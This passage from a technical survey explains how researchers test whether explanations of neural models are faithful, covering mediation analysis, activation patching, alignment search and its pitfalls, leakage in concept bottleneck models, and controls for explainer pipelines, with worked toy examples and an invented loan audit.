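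| NSG with cases from real data | Sometimes | Sometimes | No, if the features always vary together | Sometimes |
| CHIVE | If an edit separates the two grounds | If an edit separates them | If an edit separates them | If an edit separates them |

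## Mediation analysis: testing whether the explanation lies on the causal path

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an input's effect on a model's output passes through a particular internal variable, called a mediator. It does this by intervening inside the model, whereas most of the metrics in the last section only compare outputs. If a model refused a loan because of late payments, some internal variable that represents late payments should carry their effect, and changing that variable should change the decision.

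### Total, direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects in 2001. One of his examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the same definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) in the role of the aspirin. Let $Z(x)$ be the mediator's value when the model reads input $x$, and let $Y(x,z)$ be the output when the model reads $x$ but we force the mediator to take the value $z$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, then

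$$\text{total effect} = Y(x',Z(x')) - Y(x,Z(x)),$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(x',Z(x)) - Y(x,Z(x)),$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(x,Z(x')) - Y(x,Z(x)).$$

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the input had changed. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but researchers can run the same model as often as the experiment requires.

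### Activation patching

Researchers estimate the indirect effect with activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute their values from the altered activation.
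3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the Colosseum sentence.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information about the location. The size of the change is the natural indirect effect, where $x$ is the Colosseum sentence and $x'$ is the Eiffel Tower sentence. To measure the direct effect, we run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence but keep the component at its Colosseum value. Activation patching is also called an interchange intervention.

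In a small invented example, a model outputs $2a + d + a\cdot d$, where $a$ and $d$ are internal units. A third unit, $b$, doesn't affect the output. Changing the input moves all three units from 0 to 1.

| Run | $a$ | $d$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Original input, $a$ patched | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Changed input, $a$ kept at its old value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
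| Original input, $b$ patched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is 4, the indirect effect through $a$ is 2 and the direct effect is 1. The remaining 1 is the interaction $a\cdot d$, which contributes only when both units are 1. A probe on $b$ alone could detect with perfect accuracy whether the input had changed, but the indirect effect through $b$ is zero.

The interaction also makes the importance of $a$ depend on the direction of the patch. Putting the new value of $a$ into the original run raises the output by 2, while putting the old value into the changed run lowers it by 3, from 4 to 1. Both numbers are correct, so a report of a patching experiment should state which run received the patch.

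Vig and colleagues measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In their example, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

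In a similar experiment on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The other 134 heads may still contribute, since many heads reduced the effect and may partly cancel those that increased it. Interactions between heads were small, with the sum of their separate effects differing from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. Training evidently produced the bias, because the average total effect for professions was 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in a version with random weights.

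### From a sentence to an internal variable

To test an explanation in this way, we have to turn its claim into a prediction about a variable inside the model. Suppose a language model continues "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and an explainer attributes this to the plural subject. A test could go as follows:

1. Name the variable. Here it is the grammatical number of the subject, at a chosen layer and position.
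2. Locate it with pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, and keep some pairs for the test.
3. Write down what the claim predicts. If number is the main reason for "are", the indirect effect through this variable should be most of the total effect.
4. In the pairs kept for the test, patch the variable from the plural sentence into the singular one and measure how often "is" becomes "are".
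5. Repeat the whole procedure with a variable that the explainer could know only from outside, such as the year in which each sentence was published, taken from the dataset's records.

Publication year should have no effect on the verb. If patching "publication year" changes the verb about as often as patching "number", the procedure can produce effects for variables the model doesn't use, so the result for number is weak evidence that the model uses number. This control serves the same purpose as the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used for probes.

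The test in step 4 checks whether the claim is true, but not where the explainer got it. In the invented X-ray example, the explanation copied from the radiologist's report would fail because patching an internal variable for opacity would leave the score unchanged. The same explanation would pass if the classifier did use opacity, so editing the report is still necessary as a separate check.

### Ranking concepts without intervening

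Often nobody knows which internal variable stands for a concept, or the activations aren't available. One can then change the concept in the input and measure the total effect. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, define the effect of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ on a model $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}_f(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=c)\big],$$

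where $do$ means that we set the concept ourselves instead of selecting texts that already have that value. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. This is a modest requirement, since the method's scores don't have to match the sizes of the effects.

They prove that methods that use only observed data, without intervening, can fail it. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews adds 1 to its score if the review praises the food and 0.3 if it calls the restaurant quiet, but ignores service. Half of the reviews praise the food, and praise for service accompanies praise for food 90% of the time. Nobody has recorded which reviews praise the food, so the explainer can compare only service and quietness.

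Reviews that praise the service score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 higher on average than those that don't, and reviews of quiet restaurants score 0.3 higher. A method that compares these averages ranks service above quietness, but the true effect of service is 0 and that of quietness is 0.3. If the data included praise for food, comparing reviews that agree on it would remove the apparent effect of service. The proof relies on this kind of unrecorded common cause. For any non-causal method, a small change to how the data arise can produce a model and two concepts that the method ranks wrongly. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

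By the same theorem, methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. A counterfactual here is the same text with one concept changed, and the result can hold in practice only if the rewritten texts change that concept correctly. Gat and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining such texts, using restaurant reviews that people had edited as the reference. They measured the error in the estimated effects for five classifiers and 24 concept changes. The average error was 0.28 with texts written by a small model trained on human edits, and 0.30 to 0.32 with texts written by ChatGPT. Using an existing review with the desired value of the concept gave an error of 0.52 when a model trained to find close matches picked the review, and 0.66 when it was picked at random.

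A language model that rewrites reviews uses outside knowledge, such as what people complain about in restaurants. This knowledge affects which text is tested, but the scores come from the explained classifier. The rewrite can still distort the estimated effect of service if the language model also makes the food sound better when told to improve the service.

### Text explanations trained with interchange interventions

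*CAuSE* uses interchange interventions to train an explainer rather than to test one. The explained model classifies image-text pairs and consists of an encoder and a classification head. A small network passes the encoder's hidden state to GPT-2, which writes the explanation. Another network condenses GPT-2's output into a vector, from which a copy of the head has to predict the explained model's answer.

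The training combines four goals:

- GPT-2 should write explanations like those in the training data.
- The copied head should give the same prediction as the original.
- The two heads should have similar weights.
- They should also respond alike to interventions. At each step, the researchers choose 20% of the neurons in both heads, give them the values they had for another input, and penalise any difference between the resulting predictions.

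People wrote the training explanations for two of the datasets. GPT-4o wrote them for the third, on hateful memes, and the researchers checked them. In every case the wording comes from outside the classifier. The researchers trained GPT-2 only on explanations for inputs that the classifier got right, so GPT-2 didn't learn to justify answers the classifier hadn't given.

The faithfulness test alters the hidden state just enough to change the classifier's answer, then checks whether the explainer changes to the same answer. The final score combines this agreement with the share of explanations that name an answer. The table gives averages over four classifiers, with and without the last two training goals.

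| Dataset | Without interchange training and weight matching | CAuSE |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Does the text follow from the image? | 61.9 | 72.3 |
| Questions about images | 26.5 | 43.6 |

CAuSE scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. In one of the other two, it scored much lower, at 25.1 compared with 45.2. All the results come from a single random seed.

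The score covers the answer but not the reason given for it. In an explanation such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", the first word can match every change in the classifier's answer, whatever comes after "because". The interventions don't check the reason either. They alter neurons in the two heads, and the copied head takes as input a vector computed from GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, not the finished sentence. That vector can carry far more information than the words GPT-2 prints. *CAuSE* includes a proof that the explainer is causally equivalent to the classifier, but the proof concerns this whole chain of networks, while a user sees only the sentence.

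One of the explanations suggests a useful test. A classifier answered yes when asked whether a photograph showed a storm, and CAuSE's explanation was that the picture was black and white. The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a superficial shortcut. Colouring the photograph and rerunning the classifier would show whether it does.

### Maps that fit almost any network

Patching a whole component is too crude when a concept is spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, which rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. Researchers decide in advance which of these numbers will represent the concept. They swap those numbers between two runs, turn the list back into an activation with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the model.

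Researchers take the map's training targets from an algorithm they think the model may follow. They adjust $\phi$ until the model's output after a swap matches what the algorithm would output if its own variable were swapped. The share of matches on new pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is high, researchers often conclude that the model implements the algorithm (technically, that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model).

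Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is worthless if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. A perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
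- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard language models meet the second condition. This lets a flexible enough map identify which two inputs a swapped list came from, look up the algorithm's output for them, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then computes the algorithm's result, and the network only has to turn activations into outputs.

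The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then chooses the name. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all. With linear maps, the accuracy stayed closer to the model's actual performance and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

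Here the test itself introduces outside information. The map learns to do the task from the algorithm's answers, much as a probe can learn grammar from human tags. An explainer could propose an algorithm from a textbook, and a test with a flexible map would confirm it for nearly any network.

The theorem establishes that such a map exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. They take this to suggest that generalisation should be central to such analyses. They recommend using a linear map if there is reason to think the network represents the concept linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

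Philosophers have faced a similar problem with an early theory of computation, which held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. "Triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too permissive. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as the right framework, but accept that someone has to decide which maps to allow. They argue that this question is best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. This fits the experiment with new names, where a map that only memorised the task had little predictive value.

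*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. That requires a further condition, which assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

### Patches that wake a dormant path

Linear maps avoid the theorem but can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden units and combines them into an output:

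$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The input reaches the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ contains the input but isn't connected to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is dormant, since it is zero for every input.

If we run the network on inputs 1 and 5 and patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The runs differ in $h_1$, and patching along this direction uses that difference to move $h_2$ away from zero. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in this direction. Replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which shows that the pair normally contributes nothing to the output.

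Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared. The "readable part" of a direction is the part that the component's output weights can pass on.

| Location of the patch | Whole component | One direction found by DAS | Readable part of that direction |
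|---|---|---|---|
| A layer that earlier research had found unimportant | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The main stream of activations between layers | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the unimportant layer, a single direction had a large effect, although the layer as a whole did not have the expected effect. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that can't affect the rest of the model. Removing that part made little difference in the main stream. They recommend comparing the effects before and after the removal to detect the illusion.

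*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and shows that the comparison can raise false alarms. In the copying network, $h_3$ is the correct answer, but only its part along the direction (0, 2, 1) counts as readable. Patching that part from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the comparison would reject $h_3$ too. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the units artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles.

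Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the unimportant layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets about 92% right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the preference by nearly half matters even if the answer stays the same, since three such components would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that can replace one answer with another for one pair may not work for any other.

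The −8% is the most useful number in this dispute for judging explanations, because it shows that giving the layer all the values it would have had for the other sentence doesn't move the output towards the other answer. The layer therefore doesn't mediate the effect of the names' position in an ordinary run. Its activations could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their results suggest. An explanation that located the model's information about name order in this layer would be wrong about how the model normally works, even though patching one direction there changes the output.

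### Parasite features

This kind of error can occur without dormant units. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a normal English language model with one extra neuron that encodes whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single direction. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose the verb by the subject's gender.

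In this case the model regularly uses the direction that controls the verb, but the map attaches it to an unrelated concept. This can happen in real models without an artificial neuron, because they often have directions that happen to separate inputs by some feature. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that behaving correctly under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

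A parasite feature could make an explanation based on outside information pass a patching test. If an explainer learned the subject's gender from an annotation and gave it as the reason for a plural verb, the patch would seem to confirm it. Checking the total effect first would expose the error, because replacing "man" with "woman" leaves the verb singular. But if all the women in the test sentences were in groups and all the men were alone, the total effect would also seem to confirm the explanation. The test therefore needs sentences in which gender and number vary independently.

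### Unusual activations and backup pathways

A patch takes its values from a real run, but it can combine them in a way no input would. In the small model with output $2a + d + a\cdot d$, the units $a$ and $d$ always changed together, so the indirect effect of 2 comes from a state, $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, that neither input produces. Interventional Shapley values have the same weakness. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the patch in the unimportant layer pushed that layer's output outside its usual range.

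Patching can put a model in a state that no ordinary input produces, and an effect found there may be real but irrelevant to ordinary use. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activation with activations from real inputs, or by looking for an input that produces the same combination of activations. Adding a vector to an activation, as in the experiments that steered a model with edited explanations, needs the same check because the vector may not come from any run of the model.

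Backup pathways cause the opposite error, in which a true explanation fails the test. Suppose the changed input sets $a$ to 1, which makes the output 1. A backup unit $e$ also makes the output 1, but only if the input has changed and $a$ is 0. Setting $a$ to 0 in the changed run switches $e$ on, so the output stays at 1 and $a$ looks irrelevant. Patching $a = 1$ into the original run raises the output from 0 to 1, which correctly shows that $a$ affects it. Holding $e$ at 0 while setting $a$ to 0 in the changed run also shows this, because the output falls to 0.

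In this case, the direct and indirect effects no longer sum to the total effect. The indirect effect through $a$ is 1, and the direct effect is also 1 because $e$ takes over when $a$ keeps its old value, but the total effect is only 1. A sum well above the total may mean that a model has more than one way to produce the same output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and considers it the main weakness of causal methods, much as probes and attributions allow too many explanations that fit the same data. It cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. More targeted interventions, such as patching two components together, can rule out some of these explanations. Researchers should therefore test rival explanations the same way, because passing the test is weak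 evidence for an explanation if its rivals also pass.

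## Designs that tie the explanation to the computation

Checking an explanation afterwards is hard, partly because rival explanations can pass the same test. Developers can also build the model or the explainer to keep some kinds of outside information out of the explanation. The strictest designs limit what can reach the model's output. Others, which guarantee less, limit what the explainer receives or train it on the results of experiments. All of these designs have drawbacks and still leave some way for outside information to enter.

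### Hard concepts

The strictest concept bottleneck passes on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept and trains its two halves separately. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how such a model makes a prediction:

1. The concept predictor, which learned only from concept labels, gives each concept a probability.
2. The model uses these probabilities to draw 200 random sets of yes/no values.
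3. The label predictor, which learned only from true concepts, predicts the label from each set, and the model averages the results.

Because the two halves are trained independently, they can't develop a code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Models with soft concept scores still reached high accuracy, while those with hard concept values fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

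These designs usually reduce accuracy on the task. Havasi and colleagues compared several designs on the bird photographs, counting the concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training (low weight on concepts) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
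| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The last model takes the earlier concepts into account when it predicts each new one, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur won't have scales. It almost closed the gap with joint training but took about five times as long to train. The hard models also had a more flexible label predictor than the soft ones, which probably helped them.

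Even with hard values, a concept may not match its name, because a network can fill in a bird's concepts by recognising its species. The last row is consistent with this, as the model got all the concepts right almost exactly as often as it got the species right. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that even hard values of irrelevant concepts can carry information about the label, as the random planes drawn by Mahinpei and colleagues did.

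### Side channels

A hard bottleneck can't use anything that its concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of extra unnamed yes/no values (100 for the bird dataset) that the model learns on its own. With the side channel, hard models trained on only some of the concepts were as accurate as soft joint models.

The side channel can be switched off. A small extra network estimates its values from the named concepts alone, which shows what the model would predict without the additional information. The same network helps to estimate how complete the concepts are:

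$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}.$$

If the concepts and the image together provide 3 bits of information about the species, and the concepts alone provide 2.4, then $C = 0.8$.

With a side channel, a user can learn that a fifth of the information is missing from the explanation, but not what that information is. Havasi and colleagues accept that the side channel's unnamed values may be uninterpretable. Because $C$ is an average over the dataset, a particular prediction may depend entirely on the side channel. Comparing that prediction with the side channel on and off would reveal this.

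Researchers disagree about whether users can still correct a model that has a side channel. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* holds that users lose this ability, and Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) warn that an unconstrained side channel introduces its own leakage. In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, however, corrections on hospital records worked as well with a side channel as without one. On bird images, they worked nearly as well unless the model had only one or two groups of concepts. Their side channel passes only yes/no values, which may limit the damage.

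### Penalties on extra information

A model can keep soft scores if training penalises any information in them beyond their concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept but also lets it contain other information. The paper adds a penalty, called an "information bottleneck", that applies whenever a score differs from what its concept alone would predict.

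For a yes/no concept, the target $t$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to its score $s$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy score and an equally noisy target, which reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 (s-t)^2.$$

Suppose two birds with black wings get scores of 2.4 and 3.6 for "black wings". Each score has a penalty of 0.18, which would be zero if both scores were 3. Training therefore moves the scores closer together, and the noise hides the small differences that remain.

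Almudévar and colleagues measured what was left by leaving some known properties, such as the colours of the floor and wall in computer-generated scenes, out of the concepts. The "leak" in the table is the share of uncertainty about these properties that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary bottleneck | Low penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
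|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Leak | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Scenes | Accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Leak | 18.5 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | Leak | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Birds | Accuracy | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |

In the scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy. The low penalty removed most of the measured leak, yet the model still named every shape correctly. Its scores must therefore have contained information about the shape that the leak measure didn't cover. An auditor who relied only on that measure would have thought the bottleneck nearly free of leakage.

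The penalty achieved much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where even its highest setting reduced the leak by only about 5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the leak completely remains difficult for such varied data.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-CBM, a model whose training objective directly penalises leakage about the label. The penalty is a variant of the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). CTL counts a negative difference as zero, but f-CBM squares every difference, so it also penalises a score that reveals less about the label than its concept should. It estimates mutual information with smooth curves, because sorting the scores into bins would provide no gradient for training. It also passes each score through a learned curve before adding up the evidence, because an overly simple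 label predictor encourages leakage.

The table shows results for news articles with pictures and for 15 bird species. CT-CBM is a competing method that uses a side channel during training and then removes it.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: CTL | Birds: accuracy | Birds: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
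| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news articles, f-CBM reached a very low CTL and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the birds, it lost 12 points but still did better than the competing methods. With a larger underlying network, its CTL on the birds was 0.045, higher than the 0.025 for independent training.

A low CTL is weak evidence here because f-CBM is trained to reduce CTL. Replacing a model's scores with the labelled values is a better test. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers replaced more of its scores.

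Extra information can still leak through CTL in two ways. First, CTL examines each score separately, and the news dataset has 195 concepts. If each concept's score leaked 0.5% of the label's entropy and the leaks didn't overlap, the scores could together carry almost the whole label. Second, the labelled values come from models rather than human judgments. Claude wrote the list of concepts, and other networks scored each article by its similarity to them. CTL treats any extra information in those values as part of the concept, so the penalty doesn't apply to it.

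### Selecting features without seeing the rest

A bottleneck can consist of the input's own features instead of concepts. The selectors described earlier could encode a class in their choice of pixels because they saw the whole image before choosing. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example. The label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the selector reveals at most one of them:

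| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | What the predictor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

One number isn't enough to compute the sum, but the predictor can always be right because the selector reveals $x_1 = 1$ only when $x_2$ is also 1, so the predictor can infer the hidden feature from the selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids such leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection reveals.

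Their method, SUWR, satisfies this condition by choosing features step by step:

1. It starts with every feature hidden.
2. Using only what is already visible, it decides whether to stop and, if not, which features to reveal next.
3. It never hides a feature again. When it stops, the predictor uses the visible features and nothing else.

The test for leakage compared each method's accuracy with the best that any selector could reach without leakage on a problem with ten yes/no features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, so all four leaked, even though REAL-X was designed to prevent it. SUWR stayed within the limit. On six further synthetic datasets with separate test data, SUWR's predictions were at least as accurate as those of every competing method.

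To keep this guarantee, SUWR must choose its first feature without any information about the input. Revealing one feature at a time is also slow for large inputs, so for pictures of clothing SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels instead. SUWR can also pick irrelevant features, which made up 20% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 10% for INVASE.

The proof establishes which features the predictor received, but not how it used them. It also covers only the predictor that works with the selector. If developers train SUWR to imitate an existing classifier, the selected features explain the imitating model's predictions, and the original classifier may have used other features.

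### An explainer that receives one vector

For a model that already exists, developers can limit the explainer's input instead. One experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gives the explainer a single vector and its layer number, with no text. The vector is the direction of a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama 3.1 8B, and the explainer has to describe what activates the feature. The direction is the same for every input, so the explainer has no prompt to paraphrase.

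An explainer could still do well by reusing descriptions of similar features from its training set. As a control, the researchers gave each feature the description of the most similar feature in that set. A judge model rated these descriptions 58.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, compared with 76.2 for those generated by a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

The restriction is weaker for an activation from a real prompt, because inverters can recover part of the prompt from a single activation. And the explainer can still answer from its own knowledge.

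The reference descriptions are another weakness. They come from the kind of automatic pipeline that also gave good scores to random networks, so the explainer learns to imitate summaries of texts.

### Training on the results of interventions

The same paper also trains explainers on targets that come from the explained model's behaviour. In one task, the explained model, Qwen3-8B, reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers patch in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the sentence, the location of the patch and the inserted vector, and must predict whether the next word changes and, if so, to what. In the other task, a multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what happens to the answer without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer's whole prediction was right.

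| Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The experiments determine the right answers, so an explainer can't earn credit by matching someone's idea of a good explanation. But the training covers only certain kinds of intervention, and an explainer can predict their results without describing the computation. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint, answer the question, and report its answer. That would often be correct and would explain much of Qwen's lead over Llama, but it wouldn't describe how the hint worked.

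Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of behaviour, using the prompt edits from CHIVE. After answering, the model has to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its answer. The training set for Qwen3-8B contained about 37,000 such questions, and the investigations behind them cost about $26,000.

On new investigations, Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation. The skill also transferred to questions in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always replied that its verdict would change without the opinion. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model still said so too rarely, in 11% of the true cases and 0% of the false ones.

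Training on written explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. A model that can answer yes/no questions about its behaviour may therefore still write unreliable explanations of it.

### Whether models explain themselves best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* attributes Qwen's lead to privileged access to its own internals, but its results for feature descriptions suggest a narrower cause. The explained model was again Llama 3.1 8B. The second column gives the judge's rating, and the third measures how well the descriptions of whole activations predicted where those directions were active in text. Both are out of 100.

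| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, explained the newer model as well as the newer model explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly after the researchers trained a map from the smaller model's activations to its own. Much of a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a different model can share or partly learn.

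The evidence conflicts on whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, so developers can't assume that a model is the best source on itself. The same two models showed an advantage for self-explanation in the hint task but not on CHIVE's questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that both models were still learning general habits from the broader data and had not reached the stage where self-knowledge would help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than that of other models.

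### Controls for any pipeline

None of these designs blocks every route, so an explainer also needs controls. Each control below changes one thing and keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed.

| Control | Result for a faithful explainer | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the activations | Accuracy falls on questions that the input can't settle | The explainer answers from the text or its own knowledge |
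| Insert activations from another input | The explanation describes the other run | The explainer ignores the activations |
| Explain a model with different knowledge | Claims about that knowledge change to match the new model | The explainer reports its own knowledge |
| Randomise the explained model's weights | Claims about learned behaviour disappear | The claims come from the input, the training texts or the explainer |
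| Remove or shuffle the side information | The stated reasons stay the same | The reasons come from the side information |

The first control needs questions whose answers depend on the model. If the question is what the input is about, a faithful explainer may do no better than a reader of the text. With random weights, an explainer may still correctly identify which words are present, because even a random network gives different words different activations. The last control assumes the explainer can work without the side information. If it can't, shuffling that information is better than removing it, because an explainer may behave strangely when part of its usual input is missing.

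### An invented audit

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applications. Auditors take 200 applications, delete four factors from each, one at a time, and rerun the model after each deletion. An application's main factor is the one whose deletion changes the score most. Each of the four is the main factor equally often, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Explainer A reads the application, the model's activations and a loan officer's notes, which the model was never given. Explainer B reads only the application and the activations, and it learned from deletion experiments on other applications. All the numbers are made up.

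| Condition | Factor that counts as a match | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | The main factor | 70% | 52% |
| No activations | The main factor | 64% | 37% |
| Notes shuffled among applications | The main factor | 31% | – |
| Activations from an application with a different main factor | The other application's main factor | 14% | 45% |
| Model retrained to rely on a different factor | The new main factor | 15% | 44% |
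| Random weights | The trained model's main factor | 63% | 36% |

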